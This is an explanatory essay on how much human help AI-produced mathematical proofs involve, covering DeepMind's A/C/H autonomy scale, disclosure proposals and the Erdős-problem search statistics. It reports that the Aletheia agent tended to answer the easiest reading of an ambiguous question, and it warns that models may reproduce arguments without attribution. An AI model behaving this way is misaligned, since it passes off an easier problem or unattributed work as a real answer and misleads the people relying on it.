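# Autonomous or assisted: how much human help an AI proof can have and still show what AI can do

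## What "autonomous" means and where people enter a proof

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, and these proofs often start an argument about who did the work. Sometimes a person pastes in an open problem and gets a finished proof back. Sometimes a mathematician spends months with the system, deciding what to try next. The usual labels are "autonomous" and "assisted". An autonomous result is one whose core mathematical content came from an AI system, with no essential human contribution after somebody posed the problem. An assisted result is one to which people and an AI system both contributed something essential. (The wording is close to that of a scale which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, proposed at Google DeepMind.)

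The labels are harder to apply than they look. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the proof was 17 million lines of code. Accounts of the same proof credited it differently. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited Claude. A day later the journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, credited Alpöge, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, credited both. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that Alpöge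 said he had found the proof "working with Claude".

### Proofs, models and agents

A proof is a chain of steps that ends at the statement to be proved, where each step follows logically from axioms, definitions or earlier results. Traditionally, other mathematicians read the proof and decide whether it holds. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do this checking. The author writes the statement and every step in formal notation, and a small program accepts or rejects each step. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), points out that users need not trust even that program, since anyone can export a proof and run it through a checker that somebody else wrote. A checked proof therefore settles correctness. Williams reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the Riemann proof the day after the announcement.

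A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem people had in mind, a property called statement fidelity. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains vetted statements of some famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement of that hypothesis. For theorems whose statements are not in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to compare the formal version with the claim.

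A check also doesn't show where the argument came from, because Lean applies the same test to known ideas as to new ones. In 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, "working largely autonomously" in Anthropic's words. But Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians had spent years on preparatory work for a formal version.

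A language model is a program that predicts the next token, roughly the next word, from the text so far (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). The prompt is the text a person types in. An agent is a model together with software that lets it take actions such as running programs, searching the literature, keeping notes and trying again. The simplest version is a loop, described in the 4gravitons physics blog post *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, in which a second program prompts the model for an action, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. The scaffold is the surrounding software, together with the standing instructions that people wrote for it beforehand. Liu and many engineers call it the "harness".

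### From the choice of problem to the write-up

Liu divides mathematical research into six stages, one of which is solving the problem. Disputes about autonomy need a finer list because so much of the help goes into that stage. The work involves ten tasks, and a person can step in at any of them: choosing the problem, stating it precisely, choosing a strategy, supplying lemmas (the smaller results on which the main proof rests), redirecting the work when it goes off track, deciding when to stop or start again, selecting which outputs to keep, checking them, judging whether they are new, and writing them up.

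Choosing the problem can take real expertise, even though it looks like the least mathematical of these. Someone who knows both the field and the AI system can pick a problem that is well known and that the system may be able to solve. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomial maps, and thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem. Smithsonian Magazine's headline, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, credited the AI. People also chose most of the open problems for AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms and constructions. The blog post *AI discovers "X"* quotes an acknowledgement by AlphaEvolve's developers that the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of these problems and advised on how to formulate them.

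Whoever formulates a problem can supply much of the insight needed to solve it. To look for a faster way to multiply 4×4 matrices, the AlphaEvolve researchers recast the search as a continuous optimisation task that standard numerical methods can handle. Precise wording also helps by preventing an AI from solving an easier problem than the one intended. Feng and colleagues found that when a question was ambiguous, their agent Aletheia tended to choose whichever interpretation was easiest to answer, even when an expert would see at once that nobody had meant it.

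People give strategic guidance when they choose the line of attack, the easier cases to try first, or when to change course. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with agents, the researcher starts with intuitions, partial results and a list of failed attempts. The failures are useful because each rules out an approach on which an agent might otherwise spend days. People and AI can also supply lemmas to each other. Feng and colleagues describe a group of computer scientists whose theorem depended on a claim about numbers. The number theorist Carlo Pagano proved a version good enough for their purpose. Aletheia then found a sharper bound, which went into the paper, though the theorem was still mainly human work.

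Steering happens once the work is under way. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system with steering built in. When the agents get stuck, the software produces a readable report, a mathematician diagnoses the bottleneck and chooses a new direction, and the agents resume from where they stopped. The length of a hint is a poor measure of how much it helps, because one line may contain the main idea of the proof, while ten pages may contain only what the agents would soon have found themselves. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes heavier involvement, in which people broke a problem into parts, supervised the steps and corrected errors. It also said that fully autonomous proofs were not yet possible. Four months later, Feng and colleagues reported that Aletheia had worked out a family of constants in arithmetic geometry with no human intervention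 beyond posing the questions.

Restarting a failed run is also a human decision. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, after a first run failed, told it to "believe in yourself". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and, according to Anthropic, raised the share of the relevant zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The encouragement had no mathematical content, but a person still judged that a failed run deserved another, and anyone who hears only about the successful run will overestimate how often such runs succeed.

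People also influence results through selection, by choosing which problems to attempt, which outputs to keep and which successes to announce. Several of the papers that Feng and colleagues present came from lucky outcomes in a wider testing effort, in which the system made no progress unaided on most problems. For one paper, the human authors gave the same prompt to several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Selection changes what we can infer from a proof about the system's reliability, even though it adds nothing to the proof's text. To correct for it, we need to know the number of problems or attempts behind the reported successes.

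Checking a proof used to be human work almost by definition. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied and validated Claude's paper on the zeros, and wrote a short note explaining it to experts. A referee also steers the system by reporting that step four fails and letting it try again. Machines now do some of this checking too. According to Liu, twelve rounds of AI review found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking agent he helped build, then found an error and suggested repairs.

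Novelty is harder to judge. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without attribution. They searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not taken certain solutions from the literature, but conceded that a log cannot rule out that the model absorbed them indirectly. Whether a new result is worth having is a further judgement. According to RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), the difficulty lies in producing interesting results, since correct ones are fairly easy to produce.

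People wrote the final versions of all the Aletheia papers, including the one whose mathematics came entirely from the AI. They did so because they held that an author is responsible for a paper's contents and only a person can take that responsibility. A human byline is therefore weak evidence about who found the proof.

### Help given in advance

Some help comes before anyone poses the problem, because a model learns from an enormous quantity of earlier mathematics. Anthropic describes the result on the zeros as drawing on decades of work by mathematicians. That shouldn't disqualify the result, since human mathematicians learn from the literature too. But a person can usually say where an idea came from. Scientific American (2026) noted how hard it is to trace the origins of AI's mathematical ideas when it covered a quarrel over whether one group's unpublished work had influenced OpenAI's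 models.

The scaffold is the other kind of help that people supply in advance. In Rethlas, a system that Liu describes, one agent writes a candidate proof and a second agent, which has not seen the first one's reasoning, referees it. The two repeat this until the referee finds no errors or gaps. The writing agent can also consult instruction files that encode a mathematician's habits, such as building toy examples, looking for counterexamples, splitting the goal into subgoals, and, if every plan fails, asking what obstacle the plans had in common. On one problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof through its ordinary web interface, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas gave a correct one in 44 minutes. On the Manin constant conjecture, GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance when used alone but none inside Rethlas with OSVerify as referee. Liu is one of the developers,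 and these are selected cases, so they show that a scaffold can make the difference but not how often it does.

They also make the border between scaffold and guidance look odd. If a mathematician types "try a simpler case first" during the attempt, it counts as human help, but if she saved the same sentence in a file last month, it counts as part of the machine. Surely the distinction should depend on whether she knew the problem when she wrote the advice. Advice that applies to any theorem leaves the system to work out which simpler case is the right one. Hints for one particular theorem are strategic guidance, even if she saved them in a file beforehand.

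### The four-colour theorem

Computers helped with proofs long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite collection of cases, which a program then checked over hundreds of hours. Mathematicians argued for years about whether a proof too long for anyone to check by hand counts as a proof. There was much less to argue about over who had produced it, because people had supplied the reduction and the machine did work that a person could in principle have done.

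*AI discovers "X"* places AlphaEvolve on the same continuum, with people choosing and framing the task and the computer searching. That description seems about right for AlphaEvolve, but it doesn't fit a 2026 paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo on inequalities about networks, one of the papers that Feng and colleagues discuss, nearly as well. For that paper, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas, and the two mathematicians worked out the rigorous details, which reverses Appel and Haken's division of labour.

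### Three questions in one word

A result can count as autonomous even if a human posed the problem, because the definition covers only the work done after that. 4gravitons points out that if such influence counted against autonomy, a physicist's child who grew up hearing about physics and became a physicist would not be autonomous, and neither would a scientist funded by an agency with its own goals. Even with this definition, a single label for a whole proof is crude. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an AI model built with much help from AI agents, reports that the agents were close to independent at running experiments but far from it at designing the model's architecture, and concludes that autonomy is better described task by task. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that levels of autonomy measure human intervention, not intelligence or scientific merit.

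The term "autonomous" is confusing because people use it to answer three different questions: who deserves the credit, what the system can do alone, and what people can do with the system.

Who deserves credit for a proof, what an AI system can prove alone, and what people can prove with it are separate questions. Suppose a number theorist spends six years showing that a famous conjecture would follow from a certain inequality, which she cannot prove. She gives an AI system only the inequality, and it produces a proof within an hour. Most mathematicians would probably give her the larger share of the credit. Her colleagues then give the system the original conjecture fifty times, without her reduction, and it fails every time. So the system cannot prove the conjecture alone, though it can prove alone an inequality that an expert could not. She can prove the conjecture with the system's help,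 but a graduate student using the system without her reduction cannot.

Now suppose instead that the system reaches a proof by its own route in three of the fifty runs. Her proof has the same history as before, and she has the same claim to credit. But the runs now show that the system can prove the theorem alone. Her counterfactual contribution, meaning what would have been missing without her, is therefore smaller. She saved the system some extra runs, whereas in the earlier case it would not have proved the theorem without her. Even a complete transcript of her session could not have shown this.

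Arguments about real proofs often switch between these questions. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objected that many people wrongly thought AI alone had solved the problem, and pointed to Alpöge's months of guidance. That is a strong point about credit. Marcus also judged that current AI could not have solved the problem on its own, but the guidance is only indirect evidence for that claim. Testing it directly would require unguided attempts with the same system.

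Human guidance does not always help. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra, guided by experts, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in algebraic geometry that had already been proved. The same model, running in a scaffold called Pharos, found a new proof in 20 hours without human guidance.

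## Scales and disclosure rules for AI contributions

A graded scale might describe the AI's part in a proof better than a single word. Feng and colleagues proposed one in February 2026, in the paper that introduced DeepMind's agent Aletheia, and revised it in March. They took the idea from the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses to rate self-driving vehicles. Their scale has two axes, one for how much of the mathematics came from the AI and one for how much the result matters.

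Perhaps a handful of people in the world can judge a given research result, so hardly anyone who reads a headline about an AI proof can tell whether it is a major advance or trivial, even when the proof is certainly correct. AI companies benefit from this confusion. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians can benefit too, because overstating the AI's part in their own work brings publicity. The mathematicians whom DeepMind consulted wanted openness about both the AI's role and the importance of the result.

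### Three letters and five numbers

The letter indicates how autonomous the AI was. H, "primarily human", means that people produced the core mathematical content and the AI made only minor contributions, such as searching the literature, doing basic calculations, or writing routine proofs that the author could have supplied. C, "human-AI collaboration", means that people and the AI both contributed something essential. A, "essentially autonomous", means that the AI produced the result without essential human intervention.

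Feng and colleagues also have a rule for when a mathematician talks a problem over with a chatbot and something in its answer leads her to the key idea, though the chatbot's own mathematics is of no use. They would grade her paper H, even if she would never have written it without the conversation.

The number is for significance:

| Level | What a result needs | DeepMind's own results at this level |
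|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Would suit an Olympiad contest or an exercise for PhD students | Answers to several questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper | An answer to one more Erdős question |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a peer-reviewed research journal in good standing | Five papers |
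| 3, major advance | Publishable in one of the top five general mathematics journals | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Important for a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

Level 2 is deliberately broad. It covers nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones, because Feng and colleagues did not want to start arguments about whose work is better. They warn the public not to read a grade of C2 or A2 as a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. In March they wrote that, as far as they knew, no autonomous result had come close to Level 3. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a 4 on any reading of the table, and the dispute over it is about which letter it should get.

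### Three papers, three grades

The A2 paper is about eigenweights, constants that determine the exact form of a formula in arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some of these constants but could not find them all. Aletheia received three queries, one for each of three standard families of symmetry groups, known as types A, C and D. It answered the first correctly using algebraic combinatorics, a field whose techniques the three mathematicians did not know, and the other two with variants of the same method. Humans asked the questions and wrote the paper.

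Feng led the Aletheia project, posed the problem, wrote the paper and helped design the scale on which the paper is graded A. DeepMind published the prompts and outputs, so anyone with the expertise can check the grade. Without them, readers would have to take the grade on trust, and Feng's several roles would be worrying.

The H2 paper is the earlier one by Feng, Yun and Zhang, on the "arithmetic volumes" of certain spaces. Somebody had put one special case of the eigenweight calculation, whose answer the three already knew, into DeepMind's internal test set. Every model failed at first, but they got closer as researchers gave them more computing time, and eventually one succeeded. The mathematicians preferred its proof to their own and used it in their paper instead. The grade is still H because they already had a proof they could have supplied themselves.

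This history also matters for interpreting the A2 rating. DeepMind's researchers asked Aletheia for the general eigenweights because a model had just solved a special case. Selecting a problem for that reason is fine, but neither the letter nor the number in the rating records the selection.

Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo's paper on independence polynomials has the C2 rating. Physicists sometimes model a gas as molecules on the points of a network, where no two molecules may occupy neighbouring points. An allowed arrangement is called an independent set, and Lee and Seo wanted lower bounds on a weighted count of these sets. They then worked on a harder version with two kinds of molecule, in which only molecules of the same kind repel each other. Aletheia supplied the plan for that version, and Lee and Seo carried it out. In some places they kept only Aletheia's statement of a result and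 proved it independently.

### An interaction card

A letter compresses all of this a great deal, so Feng and colleagues also propose "human-AI interaction cards", short tables of what people asked and what the AI returned. They named them after model cards, the summaries that developers publish about AI models. Here is the card for the independence polynomials, in paraphrase:

| What Lee and Seo did | What the AI returned |
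|---|---|
| Asked for an inequality about independent sets, more general than a published one | Gemini 3 Deep Think gave a complete and correct proof |
| Asked for the harder version with two kinds of molecule | Aletheia gave an outline with the crucial ideas (including one called "dual sets"), ways to reduce the problem, and several key lemmas |
| Worked out the details and devised new, simpler proofs | Nothing further |

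Anyone can read this card in half a minute and see why the paper is rated C, but it omits important details. Lee and Seo also tried other models on the harder question, without success. Only a footnote in the DeepMind paper mentions these attempts, so a reader of the card sees one question and one good answer. The card also names a later version of the model than the main text, which credits the first proof to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

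Cards also suit some collaborations better than others. Feng and colleagues say their exchanges were clean enough for the format, and they print a third card for a paper that generalises one of the Erdős results. Elsewhere, though, they call the exchange behind that result too messy to replicate exactly. It seems best to treat a card as an index to the transcripts. For any C or A result, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential new insights.

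### What counts as essential

The difference between A and C depends entirely on the word "essential", which Feng and colleagues never define. They come closest in their definition of H, which calls an AI's contribution minor if the human author could have supplied it. They grade as H the paper by the computer scientists whose theorem relied on a claim about numbers, yet they report that Aletheia's bound was better than any that people or other AI systems had found. So "could have supplied it" has to mean that people could have supplied a bound good enough for the theorem, which Carlo Pagano had done. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the grade depend on how strong a bound the theorem needed.

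They offer no matching test for human contributions. The paper by the number theorist with the six-year reduction looks like a clear C. But suppose again that the system sometimes proves the whole conjecture without her. If a human contribution is inessential whenever the AI could have supplied it, her paper moves from C to A, although she wrote it the same way. If a contribution is essential whenever the finished proof relies on it, the paper stays at C, and the grade doesn't show that the system can prove the conjecture alone. Either reading is fine as long as the grader says which one they used.

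Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, applies the first reading to human credit. Guo would subtract from a paper every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. This gives a definite answer on any given day, but it is a poor record of who did what because the answer changes as the tools improve. A paper that earned full credit in January might earn very little by December.

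The rule about inspiration raises a similar problem. If a paper stays at H when an AI only inspires a person, does it stay at A when a person only inspires an AI? If someone had told Aletheia to try algebraic combinatorics on the eigenweights, that person would have contributed no step of the proof. But most mathematicians would probably call the help essential, because the choice of field was the part of the proof its human readers had not thought of. Strategic guidance often takes this form, so a scale of autonomy needs a rule for counting it.

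A result can still be rated A if people posed the question. That exemption is fair if the aim is to learn what a system can do, since somebody has to give it a question. But the amount of human help left uncounted varies. It is small for the eigenweight problem, because splitting that problem by type of group is the obvious step for an expert. Far more is left uncounted in AlphaEvolve's matrix problem, which people had already recast for the system.

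At every level, people write the final paper. Feng and colleagues keep to this even when the AI did enough that a human would have earned co-authorship, because authors are also accountable for the exposition and the crediting of earlier work, which no proof checker can guarantee. Readers therefore can't tell from the published text of a level A paper how much people tidied up the AI's work. Feng and colleagues also allow people to correct minor inaccuracies without the result losing its A.

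They present all of this as a starting point and say that any universal standard must arise "organically from the mathematical community". They may also have wanted to avoid appearing to judge their own company's work.

### Finer records

Since then other researchers have proposed records that go into more detail than a letter. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, work in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They divide a project into four stages and rate each separately:

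- Formulation: did a person state the problem, did the AI refine it, or did the AI originate it?
- Solution: did the researcher prompt a model directly, collaborate with it over many exchanges, or run it inside a scaffold?
- Verification: have the authors checked the reasoning completely, or an outside expert, or a proof assistant such as Lean, or nobody? (Numerical computations get a separate rating.)
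- Articulation: did the AI write the explanation, did the authors revise an AI draft, or did people construct the account themselves?

The formulation rating fills the gap left by DeepMind's exemption. It is strict in that an AI does not count as having originated a problem if it restates a person's problem, produces a close variant of it, or explains afterwards why it was interesting.

Within a stage, Tian and Narayanan want authors to say who contributed each component, such as a reduction, lemma or counterexample. The number theorist's paper is then easy to describe, because the reduction is hers and the AI proved the inequality. A short lemma can deserve a prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle. They admit that in a long collaboration the parts may be too intertwined to separate, and then a description of the whole paper must suffice.

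They also insist that checking an argument doesn't change where it came from. If an AI supplies a lemma and the authors verify every line, it is still the AI's lemma. A human proof that relies on an unchecked AI lemma is itself unchecked. "Mathematicians verified the proof" is easily confused with "mathematicians were involved in the proof", and DeepMind's single letter does nothing to prevent this. They helpfully put an asterisk on any rating that they inferred because the authors hadn't stated it.

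None of this shows how often the AI failed. The best proposal for reporting that is the checklist in *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose senior authors include Terence Tao. The checklist covers six kinds of evidence: whether the formal statement is faithful, exactly what was verified, how the workflow ran and what it cost, which files are available, what people contributed, and whether the result is original and significant. It then adds a seventh field, "outcome accounting", for the targets attempted, the failed or excluded branches, the proofs that the checker rejected, and the denominator behind any success rate. The survey cites audits which found that many evaluations of AI agents leave out failed or skipped runs, and that the choice of reporting rule can change the scores materially.

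Jiang and colleagues ask for a history of human interventions instead of a choice between "human" and "AI": who selected the problem, supplied definitions or references, chose among branches, corrected the meaning of a statement, searched earlier work, wrote the text, and accepted responsibility. They would keep labels like A2 only as a record of what a paper's authors claim. When they describe the eigenweights paper, they leave out the letter and say that the mathematical content reportedly came from the machine and that people did the rewriting and wrote the introduction.

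Such a history would be much better evidence than a letter, but it would take a lot of work. Jiang and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether experts can keep one as they work without making the collaboration impractical.

In *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues*, Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) worked with Co-Scientist, a Google research agent, to study how big a Chowla set can be. A Chowla set is a set of elements of a finite group whose orders are all larger than the number of elements in the set. The order of an element is the smallest number of copies of it that combine to give the identity. The mathematicians began with two broad prompts, read the answers, and then broke the problem into narrower questions.

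An appendix lists sixteen components of the paper, with what the AI produced and what people did for each. The AI derived the central reduction, which turns the question into one about how many elements have large orders, and people checked and simplified it. The AI suggested directions for studying how the maximum size behaves in large cyclic groups, while people supplied or substantially repaired the arguments. The plots involved no AI. The whole paper would presumably be a C on DeepMind's scale, and so would a paper with those roles reversed.

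According to the appendix, the AI's strongest outputs came after a mathematician had found the right intermediate problem and stated it precisely, which matters for judging the AI's capability. The table lists only ideas that ended up in the paper, so it leaves out the incorrect suggestions that people discarded.

Two further scales describe how people work with AI more than where a theorem came from. *The Agentic Researcher* has five levels: no AI, a consultant that answers questions, a typist that writes text or code without running it, a collaborator that carries out one assigned task at a time, and a research associate that follows a plan for hours or days. The most useful distinction is between the last two, because it depends on whether the system waits for a person before taking the next step. But a higher level doesn't necessarily mean that the AI contributed more. The eigenweights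 took three questions, which looks like consulting from the outside, yet at the consultant level the researcher is supposed to do the core intellectual work.

López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, proposes a scale from L0 to L5 for how directly AI-generated material enters the justification of a result. L0 means no generative AI. The levels in between cover clerical or literature help, local calculations and examples, proof search, and substantial proof generation that people then audit. At L5, the AI produces the result end to end and people reconstruct only a limited part of it.

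López-Corona also records separately what each participant contributed and which claims they are competent and authorised to endorse. The maintainer of a software library, for example, might be indispensable to a proof but unable to vouch for the theorem. To test whether anybody can vouch for it, López-Corona suggests an "understanding audit", in which the responsible people reconstruct the strategy, find errors, and apply the idea to a nearby case. The audit has no pass mark yet, and nobody has validated it. It would help determine whether human oversight is real, but not how autonomous the AI was, because a person can understand a proof perfectly without having helped to find it.

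Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, suggest counting corrections. Their "dialog report" notes each point in the record of a collaboration where one side changed the other's next technical step, in both directions. The direction matters because a card might not distinguish a conversation in which a mathematician corrected the AI a dozen times from one in which the AI corrected her. They did not run the method on the worked example in their paper, and they acknowledge that the counts depend on the coding rule.

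Three of these groups considered stating the AI's share as a percentage and decided against it. Tian and Narayanan object that measuring by time spent, number of proof steps or originality would give quite different percentages. Eigner and colleagues say that a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code can't be measured on the same scale. Aliabadi and colleagues mention an estimate that about 80% of the useful content came from the AI, but only as an example of a figure they decline to treat as a measurement. All three groups seem right, and another reason to avoid a percentage is that headlines would pick it up first.

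### What journals, societies and arXiv require

By late 2026 mathematicians had plenty of guidance on disclosing AI use but no shared way to grade it. Eigner and colleagues note that some journals require authors to state how they used AI. None of these journals, and no mathematical society, appears to have adopted DeepMind's letter scale or any other scale of autonomy.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest statement. It asks authors to include a section on "tool and computational resource disclosure", which would cover proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models. It also says that credit and responsibility should stay with people. DeepMind had consulted two of the declaration's writers, the mathematicians Jarod Alper and Johannes Schmitt, about its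 own scale.

The International Mathematical Union and the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society endorsed the declaration, which has more than 4,400 signatures but is not binding. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, the Union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The declaration also does not specify the form of the disclosure section, so an author could comply with one honest sentence that gives too little information to choose between C and A.

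arXiv, the server on which mathematicians post papers before peer review, does have a rule with teeth. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. The evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year is up, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. This is a penalty for carelessness. A proof that an AI found from start to finish is fine if somebody checked the manuscript, while a wholly human proof with one invented reference from a chatbot could get its author suspended.

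In October, Kretschmer was still urging journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure (*On AI Disclosures*, 2026). His essay includes a model disclosure, in which he names the system, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists what he used it for (finding examples and legal precedents, recalling words, helping with the bibliography), and says that he wrote all the text himself. Guo prefers that authors describe what the tools did without advertising a product. That is reasonable for assigning credit, but anyone who wants to know what a particular system can do needs its name and version.

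Journal rules are also limited to people who submit to journals, whereas an AI company can announce a theorem in a blog post. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) therefore addresses its recommendations to the companies, drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public venue where mathematicians could examine, correct and attribute AI-generated results, because journals weren't designed for an argument that emerges after hundreds of prompts.

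Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, a newsletter issue from late October, found no consensus among mathematicians on credit or disclosure. To help build one, the Simons Foundation has begun a $15 million programme that will fund, among other things, community workshops on standards for evaluating AI. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own proofs would be evaluated under those standards, are co-funding the programme.

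## The search through 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025 DeepMind gave its agent Aletheia 700 problems that a public database marked as open. DeepMind later published how many of the answers were wrong, which letter grades and interaction cards don't show. The problems came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, mostly about whole numbers, networks, or ways of arranging objects. Some are famous conjectures, and others turned out to be no harder than student exercises.

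### What "open" means

Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, started the database in 2023 because he had trouble keeping track of which problems people had solved. He built the website mainly for himself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős's wording was sometimes unclear, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each problem. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, as the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke noted in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

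Bloom marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's paper on the 700 problems, quotes a description of the label as meaning that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and not found one. The label is easily misread as meaning that mathematicians have tried the problem and failed. Published solutions can be easy to miss. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised this. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it.

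### GPT-5's ten "solutions"

In 2025 Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT to search the literature. Scientific American reports that he typed in Problem 339 and it gave him a reference to a paper with the answer. He and Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to about ten others.

In October, Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. He explained that "open" only meant "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing'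 Math*, 2025). Weil deleted the post.

Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them "as its own". That seems unfair, because GPT-5 had given Sawhney a reference, and Weil was the one who called the problems unsolved. The search was useful, because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that had already been solved, but finding ten published proofs is no evidence that a system can come up with a proof itself.

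### From 700 problems to four

DeepMind ran the search from 2 to 9 December 2025 using an agent called Aletheia. One part of Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, another checks it, and a third revises it. This repeats until the solution passes the check or Aletheia reaches a limit on attempts. Mathematicians then reviewed the answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct.

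| Stage | Number | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | Bloom's database |
| Answers returned as potentially correct | 212 | Aletheia's checker |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | Mathematicians |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | Mathematicians, including specialists |
| Answers credited as autonomous and new | 4 | Specialists and a literature search |

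Twelve answers were too ambiguous for the mathematicians to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the 63 mathematically valid answers, only 13 addressed the intended question. The other 50 addressed a different one, which was often trivial. Usually this happened because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site used. In other cases, the site's statement of the problem or Erdős's own contained a mistake. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem exactly as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then pointed out that he had misstated it.

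Several different success rates follow from these numbers:

- **13 of 200, or 6.5%,** measures how far a reader could trust an answer that Aletheia had approved. Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- **13 of 700, or 1.9%,** measures how often the whole search turned a problem marked open into a correct and relevant answer, whether the answer was new or came from an old paper.
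- **4 of 700, or 0.6%,** measures how often it produced something new. Two of the four are partial solutions, so the rate for complete ones is 0.3%.

Jiang and colleagues warn against reading 13 of 700 as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. The 0.6% figure excludes the solutions found in the literature but still treats all 700 problems as open. It could also be too low, because the mathematicians graded only what the checker accepted, and nobody knows whether it rejected any correct proofs among the other 488 problems.

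DeepMind followed Terence Tao's advice to emphasise the failures. Feng and colleagues complain that people who say AI is "accelerating science" tend to count only the cases where it saved time and leave out the hours that experts spend checking wrong answers or searching for an earlier paper with the same proof.

### The new results

Of the four new results, two answer a whole problem each (652 and 1051) and two answer one part of a problem each (654 and 1040). DeepMind's experts thought none of the four results would make a research paper by itself.

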